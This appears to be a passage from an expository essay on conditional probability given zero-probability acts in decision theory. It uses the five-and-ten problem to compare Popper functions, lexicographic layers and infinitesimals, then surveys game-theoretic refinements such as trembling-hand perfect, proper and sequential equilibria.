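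The agent could instead keep its original function and store what it has learned separately. Easwaran attributes an arrangement like this to Levi. To evaluate taking the $10, the agent would remove "I take the $5" from its stored knowledge and condition on the rest. As with restoring a saved copy of its earlier beliefs, it would also have to decide what to do with anything it had learned only because of its decision.

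### Why the rest of the agent's beliefs do not help

Functions like H and L also arise outside the three-world example. Pruss (2015), in *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities*, shows that one can take any two Popper functions on the same statements, use the first for conditions of positive probability and the second for conditions of probability 0, and always get another Popper function, which he calls a "frankenfunction".

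Only the third axiom could cause a conflict, since it involves two conditions, A and "A and B". If A has probability 0, so does "A and B", and both values come from the second function. If both conditions have positive probability, both values come from the first. If A has positive probability but "A and B" has probability 0, then P(B given A) is 0, so both sides of the equation are 0 whatever values the second function assigns.

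The axioms do require the probabilities given different zero-probability conditions to be consistent with one another. Suppose that, given that the agent takes the $10, it is equally likely to use either hand. If it has an 80% chance of receiving $10 with the left hand and a 100% chance with the right, its overall chance given that it takes the $10 must be 90%. But the agent's beliefs about conditions of positive probability don't restrict any of these numbers. It might have seen a thousand people take $10 bills and receive $10 each time, and still assign the probabilities in function L to its own case.

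A defender of Popper functions can reply that the ordinary axioms of probability are no more informative. They don't determine how likely rain is, and that isn't considered a defect. The reply is a fair defence of the mathematics. But a person with a foolish opinion about rain will get evidence from the weather, whereas an agent with function L never takes the $10 and so gets no evidence about what would happen if it did.

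Another way to narrow the choice is to require symmetry. Hájek imagines throwing an infinitely fine dart at the line from 0 to 1, with no part of the line favoured. Given that it lands on 1/4 or 3/4, he thinks the probability of 1/4 is surely 1/2. Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, shows that this answer depends on how one describes the throw. If we record the square root of the number the dart hits, the two points become 1/2 and about 0.87, and the probability density at 0.87 is about 1.7 times the density at 1/2. Someone who started from this description might therefore think 0.87 more likely than 1/2, although the question is the same.

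Myrvold observes that if we count any two points as equally likely whenever each has probability 0, we must do so even when the probability is sharply concentrated around one of them and the other lies far outside the peak. He argues that we choose symmetry conditions, and that they can conflict with one another or with other rules we want to keep. He does not claim that such conditions are always wrong.

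In infinite cases, requiring symmetry can make conditional probabilities trivial. Suppose a Popper function is defined given every countable set of points in the plane, and no shift, rotation or reflection changes its values. Every finite set of points is then abnormal, so given that a dart hit one of two particular points, every statement has probability 1. This problem does not arise in a model with two acts and three worlds. It could matter for an agent that chooses a point in space to move to, if its designer hoped to derive the missing conditional probabilities from the symmetry of the space.

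Myrvold advises leaving most probabilities given zero-probability conditions undefined. Statisticians use formulas that give the probability of some data for each exact value of an unknown quantity, even when each exact value has probability 0. Myrvold proposes treating these formulas as auxiliary functions that come with the statistical model and help calculate other probabilities. Statisticians can leave the conditional probabilities themselves undefined because their final answers never depend on a single value of probability 0. An agent comparing two bills, however, needs a number for each. It could store "taking the $10 yields $10" as an auxiliary function, but it would then be relying on a model of what acts lead to, much as CDT does.

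### Does every pair of statements need a value?

Easwaran has a different objection, that an event and a condition may not be enough to fix a probability. He appeals to a principle called conglomerability. If you are about to learn which of several possibilities is true, and your probability for B would be at least 0.7 whatever you learned, it should be at least 0.7 already.

Two-place functions can violate this principle when there are infinitely many possibilities. In Easwaran's example, two independent lotteries each draw a whole number, and each number has probability 0 of being drawn. B is the statement that the first number is larger than the second. If you learn the first number, only finitely many values of the second are smaller, so B has probability 0. If you learn the second number, only finitely many values of the first are not larger, so B has probability 1. Whatever probability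 you initially gave B, at least one of these results contradicts the principle.

His solution is to make the conditional probability depend also on the set of alternatives the condition comes from, so the same condition can give different probabilities when it comes from different sets. His main evidence for this dependence is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, which concerns points on a sphere. He argues that decision theory loses nothing by this, because an agent's available acts already form a set of alternatives.

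The proposal changes little for the five-and-ten problem. There are only two alternatives, "take the $5" and "take the $10", and conglomerability holds automatically with two. Easwaran notes that his approach lets us change the values for any group of alternatives whose total probability is 0 without breaking its rules. Taking the $10 has probability 0, so functions H and L are both still allowed.

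Easwaran also doubts that anyone needs these values. He compares conditional probabilities to statements like "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", which we accept because we might be wrong about Oswald. He thinks such statements serve no purpose once we have completely ruled out the condition, and that the probabilities of outcomes given acts an agent did not perform are irrelevant to decision theory. This is plausible after the agent has acted. But he also says that decision theory needs probabilities given every possible act, and taking the $10 is still possible for an agent that is certain it will take the $5.

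The Kennedy example also shows an ambiguity in the stored values. If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else certainly did, but it is much less clear that someone else would have killed Kennedy if Oswald hadn't. Easwaran understands conditional probability in the first way, Stalnaker's counterfactual probabilities fit the second, and the axioms allow either. An agent that believes only damaged circuits could lead it to take the $10 might store −90 as the act's value if it considers what taking the bill would reveal, and 10 if it considers what taking the bill would cause.

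The axioms therefore guarantee only one of the four tests for a repair, agreement with the ratio formula. Popper's axioms allow the act of taking the $10 to be abnormal, so they do not ensure a usable value for every available act. Hosiasson-Lindenbaum's stronger system does ensure one, provided the act is consistent with the background logic and the agent has not updated on its own decision. Neither system prevents the self-confirming error, as function L shows, and both leave the choice between L and H to whoever writes the agent's beliefs.

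## Ordered layers of probability and infinitesimals

Kemeny's ordered lists give a more concrete way to represent a Popper function. A lexicographic probability system is an ordered list of probability measures, or layers. Later layers matter only where earlier ones give the condition probability zero or rank the options equally. In *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) worked out how a person with such beliefs would choose. They wanted a theory in which someone can treat an event as negligible without ignoring it.

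### Comparing bets layer by layer

Their example is a gambler betting on a die. Her first layer gives each of the six faces probability 1/6, her second gives each of the twelve edges 1/12, and her third gives each of the eight corners 1/8. To evaluate a bet, she calculates its expected utility under each layer, which produces a list of numbers. She compares two bets by the first place where their lists differ, the way a dictionary orders words.

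Suppose one bet pays $v if the die lands on face 1, and another pays $1 if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. Under layer one, the bets are worth v/6 and 1/6, so she takes the first if v is greater than 1 and the second if v is less than 1. If v is exactly 1, the bets tie under layer one but are worth 0 and 1 under layer two, so she takes the second, and no value of v makes her indifferent.

Standard theories of subjective expected utility, such as Leonard Savage's, exclude such preferences. The version Blume and colleagues start from does so with an Archimedean axiom. If someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, the axiom requires that some lottery between X and Z, with a chance of X below 1, is better than Y, and that another is worse. The gambler violates this axiom. Suppose X pays $1 on face 2 or any edge, Y pays $1 on face 2 alone, and Z pays nothing. She prefers X to Y and Y to Z. But any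 lottery that gives her X with probability below 1, even 0.999999, and otherwise nothing reduces her chance of winning on face 2, so she prefers Y to it. Blume and colleagues require the axiom only for bets that differ in a single state of the world. They prove that a person who satisfies this weaker axiom, along with the usual others, chooses as if she had one utility function and a list of layers.

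Their theory still allows an event to be null in Savage's sense, meaning that she is indifferent between any two bets that differ only if the event occurs. Corners would be null for a gambler who had only the first two layers. A stronger version of another axiom excludes null events by requiring her to rank prizes the same way in every state. Every state then has positive probability in some layer.

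### Two layers in the five-and-ten problem

To condition on a statement, the agent discards every layer that gives the statement probability 0 and applies the ratio formula within each remaining layer. If no state is null, at least one layer always remains.

The agent in the earlier example would have to pay $100 for repairs if cosmic rays had damaged its circuits. In layer one it certainly takes the $5. In layer two it takes the $10, and its circuits are usually undamaged.

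| World | Payoff | Layer one | Layer two | Layer two, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes $5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes $10, circuits sound | 10 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| Takes $10, circuits damaged | −90 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Conditioning on taking the $5 discards layer two and gives a value of 5. Conditioning on taking the $10 discards layer one and gives 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−90) = 9, so the agent takes the $10. With the altered layer two, the value of the $10 is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−90) = 0, and the agent takes the $5, as it expected. The agent switches to the $5 when the probability of damage in layer two exceeds 5%.

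The two versions of layer two differ much as functions H and L did. An agent with the altered version makes the self-confirming error if its circuits are in fact sound.

The theorem of Blume and colleagues also gives this calculation only limited support. It covers comparisons between two bets given the same event, whereas the agent is comparing its payoff given one act with its payoff given another. Extending the theorem to compare 5 with 9 is natural but requires an extra assumption. The theorem also derives a person's layers from her preferences among bets on every state. Here the states include the agent's own acts, and Levi and Spohn thought that bets on those would reveal only what the agent wants. The programmer would have to write layer two directly rather than derive it from preferences.

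### Breaking ties and valuing an unchosen act

When the gambler compares bets before the throw, her lower layers can only break ties. For example, one bet might pay $1 on face 1, and another might pay $1 on face 1 or any edge. The first is weakly dominated, meaning that the other is never worse and is sometimes better. Someone who simply gives the edges probability 0 is indifferent between them, but the gambler chooses the second. Blume and colleagues prove that a person with no null states never prefers a weakly dominated bet to the one that dominates it. This caution is very limited, because she would not give up a cent of expected payoff on the faces for a million dollars on the edges.

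When the agent evaluates taking the $10, layer two determines the act's whole value rather than breaking a tie. Conditioning on the act removes layer one, so the act has no value under that layer.

Hammond's *Elementary Non-Archimedean Representations of Probability for Decision Theory and Games* (1992) describes a one-person problem in which breaking ties with a second layer of probability and comparing conditional values lead to the same choice. With probability 1, a chance event ends the game and the player gets 1. With probability 0, she instead reaches a choice between 2 and 0. Her ordinary expected utility is 1 whichever she plans to choose, so it doesn't favour either plan. If she reaches the choice in the second layer, the plans are worth (1, 2) and (1, 0), and the second entries break the tie in favour of choosing 2. Conditional on reaching the choice, her options are worth 2 and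 0, which also favours choosing 2. The two methods agree because the same chance event precedes both options. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent conditions on a different event for each option, so only the conditional values help.

Blume and colleagues point out that Roger Myerson's conditional probability systems supply probabilities given every possible event but allow weakly dominated choices. *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* (Halpern, 2018) gives an example in which a second layer breaks a tie without adding any conditional probabilities. Layer one gives each of two worlds probability 1/2, and layer two gives the first world probability 1. The agent prefers $1 in the first world to $1 in the second, but prefers $1.01 in the second world to $1 in the first. Layer two adds no conditional probabilities because layer one already gives both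 worlds positive probability.

### The same calculation with infinitesimals

An agent can get the same results from a single probability function if some of its probabilities are infinitely small. A positive infinitesimal is a number greater than 0 but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. No real number fits this description, but some larger number systems contain such numbers. Wenmackers's *Infinitesimal Probabilities* recounts that Leibniz used infinitesimals in developing calculus, Berkeley mocked them as "ghosts of departed quantities", and Abraham Robinson gave them a consistent foundation in the 1960s.

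Let ε be a positive infinitesimal. Suppose the agent gives probability 1 − ε to taking the $5, 0.99ε to taking the $10 with sound circuits, and 0.01ε to taking the $10 with damaged ones. By the ratio formula, the value of taking the $10 is

(0.99ε × 10 − 0.01ε × 90) / ε = 9ε/ε = 9.

If the agent divides ε into 0.9ε and 0.1ε instead, the value is 0. The two splits give the same values as the two versions of layer two. Since ε cancels, replacing it with 7ε or ε² throughout would not change the value, which depends only on how the agent divides the infinitesimal between sound and damaged circuits.

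Further layers correspond to higher powers of ε. If taking the $10 with sound circuits has probability ε and taking it with damaged circuits has probability ε², the expected value of taking the $10 is (10 − 90ε)/(1 + ε), which is infinitesimally below 10. Swapping the two probabilities puts the expected value infinitesimally above −90.

The gradual revision that Skyrms described works badly here. If the $10 is worth 9 and the $5 is worth 5, each step of the multiplying rule raises the odds of taking the $10 by a factor of 9/5, so the odds are still infinitesimal after any finite number of steps. An agent that compares the two values directly can take the $10 at once.

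Infinitesimals also don't help a logically omniscient agent whose code outputs "take the $5". If it knows its code, it must assign a probability of exactly 0 to taking the $10, whichever number system it uses.

### When the three frameworks agree

Popper functions, layers and infinitesimals give matching values in the small examples so far. Whether they always match depends on the number of possible worlds and on which differences count as a mismatch.

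| Frameworks | Finitely many worlds | Infinitely many worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Popper functions and layers | They match one to one if no two layers give positive probability to the same world | They match one to one under a suitable version of that condition if all the probabilities are countably additive, but not in general |
| Layers and infinitesimals | They match one to one if we identify systems that rank all bets alike | Every layered system has an infinitesimal equivalent, but some infinitesimal probabilities have no layered equivalent |
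| Popper functions and infinitesimals | They match one to one if we ignore infinitesimal differences in conditional probabilities | The same |

Countable additivity means that the probability that one of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Spohn proved in 1986 that Popper functions and layers match when this holds. Halpern credits Robert Stalnaker with an example of a Popper function that is not countably additive and that no layered system matches. In the example, someone draws a whole number at random, with every number equally likely. A Popper function can give any single number probability 0 and still make each of the numbers 1 to 10 equally likely given that the draw is one of them. A layered system would need a layer that gives every number the same positive probability, but the probabilities of enough numbers would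 then add up to more than 1. An infinitesimal function can give each number probability ε. Halpern also constructs countably additive infinitesimal probabilities that no layered system matches.

Vann McGee proved the correspondence between Popper functions and infinitesimals in 1994. As Brickhill and Horsten (2018) state his theorem in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, for every Popper function on a language, there is an infinitesimal-valued probability function that gives only contradictions probability 0 and has conditional probabilities infinitesimally close to those of the Popper function. McGee starts with parts of the language built from finitely many basic statements. He sorts the statements in each part into ranks, uses higher powers of an infinitesimal ε for the more remote ranks, and combines the parts. The other direction is easier,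 because rounding each conditional probability to the nearest real number turns an infinitesimal-valued function into a Popper function.

McGee concluded that "these two approaches amount to the same thing". Halpern disagrees, because rounding can change what an agent prefers. If two worlds have probabilities 1/2 + ε and 1/2 − ε, the agent slightly prefers a bet on the first, but after rounding it is indifferent. In this example, rounding loses only information that breaks a tie, which doesn't matter for an agent that just needs to know whether the $10 is worth 9 or 0.

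Halpern's results also bear on Levi's preferred theories, which assign probabilities to outcomes given each act but not to the acts themselves. Any such set of conditional probabilities fits at least one layered system, and usually many. One system might put taking the $5 in layer one and taking the $10 in layer two, another might do the opposite, and a third might put both in layer one, but taking the $10 has the same value in all of them.

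### Hammond's case for infinitesimals

Hammond argues that layers are inadequate when several independent events each have probability 0. Suppose that the agent would take the $10 only if cosmic rays damaged its circuits or a harmless glitch occurred, and that these events are independent. The agent has one two-layer system for the damage and another for the glitch. In each system, the first layer gives the event probability 0 and the second gives it probability 1.

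To evaluate taking the $10, the agent must know how likely damage without a glitch is compared with a glitch without damage. Hammond shows that the two separate systems don't determine this. In the combined system, the share of probability that goes to damage alone could be any number α from 0 to 1, with the rest going to the glitch alone. The value of taking the $10 is then 10 − 100α, which can range from −90 to 10.

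Infinitesimal probabilities of independent events can be multiplied, just as ordinary ones can, to find the chance that both events occur. If damage has probability 2ε and the glitch has probability ε, then damage alone has probability 2ε(1 − ε) and the glitch alone has ε(1 − 2ε). Given that the agent takes the $10, the probability of damage is infinitesimally close to 2/3, and the act is worth about −57. Hammond uses ratios of polynomials in ε, which form the smallest number system that contains the real numbers and one infinitesimal. He concludes that decision theory needs probabilities at least this rich.

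His argument shows that infinitesimals can carry information that separate layered systems lack. But someone still has to decide that damage is twice as likely as the glitch, rather than half as likely or infinitely less likely. Halpern's work also raises a doubt about how much independence means here. In one of his examples, two events each have probability ε, and the probability of both is either ε² or ε³. The events are independent only in the first case, but an agent would rank every bet the same way in both, so its choices wouldn't show whether it considered the events independent.

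### Objections to infinitesimals

Critics have argued that infinitesimal probabilities are arbitrary. Robinson's methods produce many systems of "hyperreal" numbers, and Wenmackers notes that none is canonical. According to Pruss's *Underdetermination of infinitesimal probabilities* (2018), Hájek tentatively, and Easwaran (2014) more definitely, concluded that the choice of system makes such probabilities unsatisfactory. Pruss disputes their premise that nobody can specify a particular system, but still considers the infinitesimal values underdetermined. For a problem with finitely many worlds, Hammond can reply that his number system is completely explicit. In the five-and-ten problem, the size of ε also cancels out. The difficult choice is whether to divide ε 99 to 1 or 9 to 1, and an agent with layers or a Popper function faces the same choice.

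Infinite sums cause further difficulties. Among the real numbers, 1 is the smallest number that is at least as large as every term in the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. Once there are infinitesimals, 1 − ε also exceeds every term. Halpern shows that, as a result, an agent may prefer one bet to every bet in a steadily improving series, yet prefer the bet that the series approaches to that one. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018), in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, defend a theory that gives every possible event a positive probability and has its own rule for adding infinitely many probabilities. These difficulties don't arise with two bills and three worlds, because there are no infinite sums.

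Brickhill and Horsten mention the complaint that infinitesimals draw finer distinctions than our intuitions justify. An agent can address this by rounding its conditional probabilities, but it will then be unable to break some ties.

A more practical danger is mixing infinitesimal and ordinary probabilities. Cosmic rays occasionally damage circuits, so a designer might assign an ordinary probability of one in a billion to damage that makes the agent take the $10. If the designer assigns an infinitesimal probability to taking the $10 with sound circuits, then damage is infinitely more likely than sound circuits when the agent takes the $10. The agent therefore values the $10 at almost exactly −90. To avoid this, the designer must make a deliberate choice of the $10 much more likely than damage that causes the same act, which requires an ordinary probability.

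### After the agent has decided

An agent that has decided to take the $5 can use either layers or infinitesimals to preserve its earlier judgement about the $10, but only if it doesn't condition on its decision. Conditioning a layered system on "I take the $5" discards layer two, which contains the value of the $10. Conditioning a probability function with infinitesimals on the same statement reduces the probability of taking the $10 from ε to exactly 0.

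The agent could instead rearrange its beliefs so that layer one contains its old probabilities given that it takes the $5, and layer two contains its old probabilities given that it takes the $10. In the infinitesimal version, it would lower the probability of taking the $10 to ε without changing any probability conditional on that act. KTH's *Revising Probabilities and Full Beliefs* (2020) describes a similar idea of Sven Ove Hansson's, who uses infinitesimal probabilities to keep track of propositions that a person doesn't currently treat as serious possibilities but may have to reconsider.

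An agent that valued the $10 at 9 while it was undecided still values it at 9 after rearranging its beliefs, and it can notice that taking the $5 was a mistake. An agent that was certain from the start that it would take the $5 has no earlier judgement to preserve.

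## Small mistakes in game theory

Game theorists had to deal with zero-probability moves decades before anyone wrote about the five-and-ten problem. A player's strategy covers every situation that could arise in a game, including those that follow a move nobody expects. These parts matter, since a player may avoid a move only because of what she thinks would follow it.

### Empty threats

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only her own. In *Strategic Equilibrium*, van Damme (2002) adapts a game from Reinhard Selten. It has two Nash equilibria in which nobody randomizes, and one of them makes little sense. A firm decides whether to enter a town where a chain store has no competition. If the firm enters, the store either fights a price war or yields part of the market. The firm's payoff comes first in each cell.

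| | Store would fight | Store would yield |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays out | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Firm enters | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

In the sensible equilibrium, the firm enters and the store yields. In the other, the store plans to fight, so the firm stays out and gets 1 rather than the 0 it would get from a fight. The store gets 3 whatever it plans, since the firm never enters. But the threat is empty, because if the firm did enter, the store would get 0 by fighting and 1 by yielding.

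Nash equilibrium allows the store's threat to fight because entry has probability 0. The store's expected utility is 3 whether it plans to fight (1 × 3 + 0 × 0) or to yield (1 × 3 + 0 × 1). To compare the plans given entry, the store would have to divide by the probability of entry, which is 0.

A firm can also stay out because it is wrong about the store. Van Damme recounts that in 1993 Fudenberg and Levine defined "self-confirming equilibria", in which players are right about the moves they observe but may be wrong about moves that never come up. A firm that wrongly expects a fight stays out and never learns that the store would have yielded. An agent that undervalues the $10 bill stays wrong for the same reason, although the firm's error is about someone else's response.

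Selten's first remedy, in 1965, was subgame perfection. It requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that could be played as a game of its own. The store's decision after entry is such a part, so the store must yield. *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (Hillas and Kohlberg, 1996) shows that this remedy fails easily. In its example, the first player can enter in two ways that the second player cannot tell apart. The second player should respond the same way to both, but her decision no longer starts a separate game, so subgame perfection does not rule out the empty threat.

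### Selten's trembling hand

Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, dealt with this problem by giving every move a probability above zero. He supposed that players sometimes make moves they did not intend, as if their hands trembled. His test has three steps.

1. Give each player a small probability ε of slipping at each decision, and let a slip lead to every available move with some positive probability. Every move then has a minimum probability. If a player slips with probability 0.01, and a slip is equally likely to produce either of two moves, she makes each move with probability at least 0.005.
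2. Find the Nash equilibria of this perturbed game, in which the players know about the slips and choose their intentions accordingly.
3. Repeat this with smaller and smaller slips. If the equilibria approach some set of strategies as the slip probabilities shrink to 0, those strategies form a perfect equilibrium of the original game.

If a player slips with probability ε, her actual probability of making a move is (1 − ε) times the probability she intends, plus ε times the probability that a slip produces that move.

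Suppose the firm intends to stay out but enters by mistake with probability 0.005. Planning to fight gives the store 0.995 × 3 + 0.005 × 0 = 2.985, and planning to yield gives it 0.995 × 3 + 0.005 × 1 = 2.990. The store therefore intends to yield, and fights by mistake with probability 0.005. Entering gives the firm 0.995 × 3 = 2.985 and staying out gives it 1, so the firm prefers to enter. The same reasoning works for any smaller probability of a mistake, so the equilibrium with the empty threat is not the limit of equilibria with mistakes. Only the equilibrium in which the firm enters and the store yields is perfect.

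The store's overall gain from yielding is only 0.005, and it shrinks to 0 as the probability of a slip does. Given entry, the gain is 0.005/0.005 = 1, and it stays 1 however small that probability becomes. The 0.005 probability of entry is a tremble, a small positive probability given to an act that would otherwise have probability 0. A limit conditional is a probability given a zero-probability act, defined as the limit of ordinary conditional probabilities as the trembles shrink to 0.

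Selten proved that every finite game in which players never forget what they knew or did has at least one perfect equilibrium. As van Damme stresses, a perfect equilibrium has to be robust to only one way of assigning small probabilities to mistakes, not to all of them.

An equilibrium that survives the test can be worse for the players than one that fails it. Dán (2025) gives an example in *Computational Game Theory*. Apart from one worthless move for each player, the game is a choice between A and B. The players get 1 each if both choose A and 2 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 2 and the other gets 0. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switched to A would still get 2. But if the other player slips from B to A with probability δ, then A is worth 2(1 − δ) + δ = 2 − δ and B is worth only 2 − 2δ. Each player therefore switches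 to A, and in the only perfect equilibrium they get 1 each.

### Making costlier mistakes rarer

Selten's test does not restrict which mistakes are more likely than others. Van Damme uses the following game to show why this matters. Ann can leave, choose Top or choose Bottom, and Bob chooses Left or Right. Ann's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Top | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
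| Bottom | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

Suppose Ann intends to leave and Bob intends to choose Right. If Ann slips to Bottom with probability 0.01 and to Top with probability 0.0001, then any slip is about 99% likely to be to Bottom. Given a slip, Right is worth about 1.98 to Bob and Left is worth 1, so he prefers Right. Ann prefers leaving, which gives her 2, to Top, which gives her about 1. If the probabilities of both slips shrink to 0 while Bottom remains much more likely than Top, Leave and Right form a perfect equilibrium.

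But Bottom is a strange mistake to expect, because Top gives Ann a higher payoff whatever Bob does. If the game did not include Bottom, Bob would prefer Left after any mistake, and the equilibrium would not be perfect. So adding a move Ann would never want to make has changed which equilibria are perfect.

Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, rules this out by requiring worse mistakes to be much rarer. It starts with strategies that give every move positive probability. If one move is worse for a player than another, given what the others are doing, its probability must be at most ε times the other's. A proper equilibrium is the limit of such strategies as ε shrinks to 0. With ε = 0.01, Ann plays Bottom by mistake at most a hundredth as often as Top. If she does make a mistake, Bob's expected payoff from Right is at most about 0.02, so he chooses Left. Ann's best move is then Top,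 which gives her 3, so Leave and Right form a perfect equilibrium but not a proper one.

Myerson worked out a similar refinement in a 1974 student essay, independently of Selten. He published the essay in 1996, with a historical preface, as *An early paper on the refinement of Nash equilibrium*.

### Beliefs after an unexpected move

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, made the beliefs behind such choices explicit. A sequential equilibrium consists of the players' strategies together with each player's beliefs about what has happened whenever it is her turn, including turns that the strategies give probability 0. It has two requirements:

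- Each decision must be part of the best strategy for the rest of the game, given the player's beliefs and the other players' strategies.
- The beliefs must be consistent. There must be a sequence of fully mixed strategies, meaning strategies that give every move positive probability, that approaches the equilibrium strategies. The beliefs that the ratio formula produces along this sequence must approach the equilibrium beliefs.

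Suppose Bob learns that Ann has not left, but not whether she chose Top or Bottom. If she slips to Top with probability δ and to Bottom with probability 2δ, Bob's belief in Bottom is 2δ/3δ = 2/3, and it stays there as δ shrinks to 0. If the probabilities are δ and δ², his belief in Bottom is δ/(1 + δ), which shrinks to 0. Any belief from 0 to 1 is consistent with some sequence of slip probabilities. Right is best for Bob whenever he thinks Bottom is at least as likely as Top, so Leave and Right form a sequential equilibrium.

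The result changes if Ann first decides whether to leave and then, if she stays, chooses between Top and Bottom. At the second step, Top is better for her whatever Bob does, so she intends Top and plays Bottom only by another slip. Bob's belief in Bottom must then shrink to 0, so he chooses Left, and Ann stays.

Hillas and Kohlberg regard such pairs of games as strategically identical, because Ann could have planned both steps in advance. Selten thought the order of moves held information missing from a payoff table. Myerson's approach gives the same answer in both versions of this game. In general, a proper equilibrium of a payoff table leads to a sequential equilibrium outcome in every sequential game with that table.

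Every perfect equilibrium is also sequential, but not every sequential equilibrium is perfect. In Dán's game the players move simultaneously and never have to interpret an unexpected move, so both choosing B is sequential although it is not perfect. Selten requires a player's choice to be best while slips are still possible, whereas Kreps and Wilson require it to be best only in the limit as the chance of slips goes to zero, where A and B tie. Van Damme reports that the two concepts agree for almost all payoffs.

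The limit conditionals in a sequential equilibrium are closely related to the layered beliefs already described. Blume and colleagues point out that Kreps and Wilson suggest a lexicographic procedure for forming beliefs, similar to their own. Someone still has to choose the sequence of fully mixed strategies, just as someone has to specify the second layer of beliefs.

### What a slip reveals about a player

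Selten describes a slip as "momentary insanity". Each slip is independent of all the others and of what the player intended, so the other players can infer nothing about her beyond the slip itself. They must still expect her to act rationally from then on, apart from further rare slips.

Treating unexpected actions as independent mistakes becomes hard to believe when they accumulate. Suppose a chain store faces a different firm in each of several towns. Its strategy is to yield everywhere, but in each town it fights by mistake with probability 0.01. If it fights in five towns in a row, the sixth firm must conclude that five independent mistakes occurred, which had a probability of one in ten billion. If the firm had initially given even a one-in-a-million probability to the store preferring to fight, that preference would now be about 10,000 times likelier than five mistakes. Kreps and Wilson,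 and separately Milgrom and Roberts, built models in 1982 that include a small probability that the store prefers to fight. In these models, as van Damme reports, the store fights early on even if it would rather yield, and firms stay out while many towns remain.

*Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games* (Myerson and Reny, 2020) cautions that the perturbations called trembles need not be mistakes. Hillas and Kohlberg suggest treating them as a player's slight uncertainty about what the others will do. Dilmé, in *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies*, interprets them using slightly different payoffs and a small probability that a player follows a fixed pattern of behaviour.

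These interpretations can support different conclusions. If Bob concludes from Ann's unexpected decision to stay that her payoffs are not what he thought, he may reasonably expect Bottom even in the two-step version of their game, and Right makes sense again. Hillas and Kohlberg report that every Nash equilibrium becomes defensible if an unexpected move can also show that other players' payoffs differ from the description. The empty threat would then be defensible too, because entry might be a sign that the store enjoys price wars. The debate over backward induction, the method of solving a game from its last move, is mainly about whether players should continue to assume rationality after an irrational move.

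Kreps and Wilson offered an interpretation in which a surprise does reveal something. A surprised player adopts a new hypothesis about the strategies everyone has been using and derives her beliefs from it. Kreps and Wilson claimed that consistent beliefs can always be derived this way, but Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, found that this is false. Van Damme thinks the interpretation was unconvincing anyway, because it is odd for a player who has concluded that the others were following different strategies to expect them to follow the original ones from now on.

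### Games with infinitely many moves

A player who can choose any number between 0 and 1 cannot give every choice positive probability, because at most countably many choices can have positive probability. One response is to require only that every interval, however short, have positive probability. Myerson and Reny show that this can miss the choices that matter. In one of their games, chance draws a number, player 1 sees it and names a number, and player 2 sees both and then names a number too. Each player gets 1 if all three numbers match and 0 otherwise.

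Both players should copy the first number. Suppose instead that each ignores what she sees and picks a number at random. Every interval has positive probability, but player 1 matches the first number exactly with probability 0. The test therefore never checks how player 2 would respond to a match, and strategies that give both players an expected payoff of 0 pass it.

Myerson and Reny's solution uses a large family of perturbed strategies. No strategy in the family gives every choice positive probability, but each choice has positive probability from some point in the family onwards.

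They also find that chance has to tremble too. In another game, player 1 can either let chance draw a number between 0 and 1 or name one herself. Letting chance draw is always best for her, and player 2 sees the number but not where it came from. Chance gives each exact number probability 0, so if player 1 names 0.37 by mistake with any positive probability, a player 2 who sees 0.37 must conclude that player 1 made a mistake. The same argument applies to every other number, so player 2 would be certain of a mistake whatever number she saw, although beforehand she was certain there would be none. This violates conglomerability, the principle behind Easwaran's objection to two-place probabilities.

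Perturbing chance as well removes the problem but introduces others. Myerson and Reny give an example in which two chance quantities are independent, but the perturbation makes one value of the first evidence of a bad value of the second. They therefore consider restricting how chance can be perturbed.

Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, instead consider only games in which players' information about earlier moves varies smoothly with those moves. This usually means that players observe the moves with some noise, and it excludes games in which someone sees another player's exact choice from a continuum. Flesch, Kops and colleagues (2025), in *A general definition of perfect equilibrium*, cover a wider class of games in which players choose simultaneously. They consider every pattern of which sets of actions have positive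 probability, and require suitable trembles for each pattern.

An agent choosing between two bills faces none of these difficulties, but one choosing an exact price or steering angle might.

### A player's own move

Trembles supply beliefs about what other players do. At the moment of choice, game theory treats the player's own move as a free variable. To evaluate an act, the player inserts it into the game and leaves the probabilities of everyone else's moves unchanged:

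value of act a = sum over the others' possible moves b of P(b) × payoff(a, b).

P(b) is not conditional on a, and the formula never divides by the probability of a. The firm's probability of entering therefore doesn't affect its comparison of entering with staying out, even if that probability is 0. Spohn's *How to Make Sense of Game Theory* describes a player as maximizing expected utility given her probabilities for the possible states of the world, which include the other players' actions.

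For the same reason, trembles don't change what players choose in the twin prisoner's dilemma. They slightly change the probability that the twin cooperates, but defecting has a higher payoff whatever that probability is, so both players defect, as CDT recommends. Spohn's later theory of dependency equilibria lets a player's beliefs about the others depend on her own act.

A player may still have probabilities for her own later moves. Selten's "agent normal form" treats each of a player's decisions as made by a separate agent with the same goals, so she regards her later slips much as she regards other people's. Suppose Ann can let Bob make a decision or make it herself a moment later, and gets 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If she expects to slip with probability 0.02 and expects Bob to slip with probability 0.01, her expected payoff is 0.99 if she lets Bob decide and 0.98 if she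 decides herself.

In van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium, she ignores her own future slips, so deciding herself is worth 1. Blume and Meier (2019) object in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* that she should not overlook these slips, which are a real possibility. In both versions, however, she does not condition on letting Bob decide when she evaluates that option.

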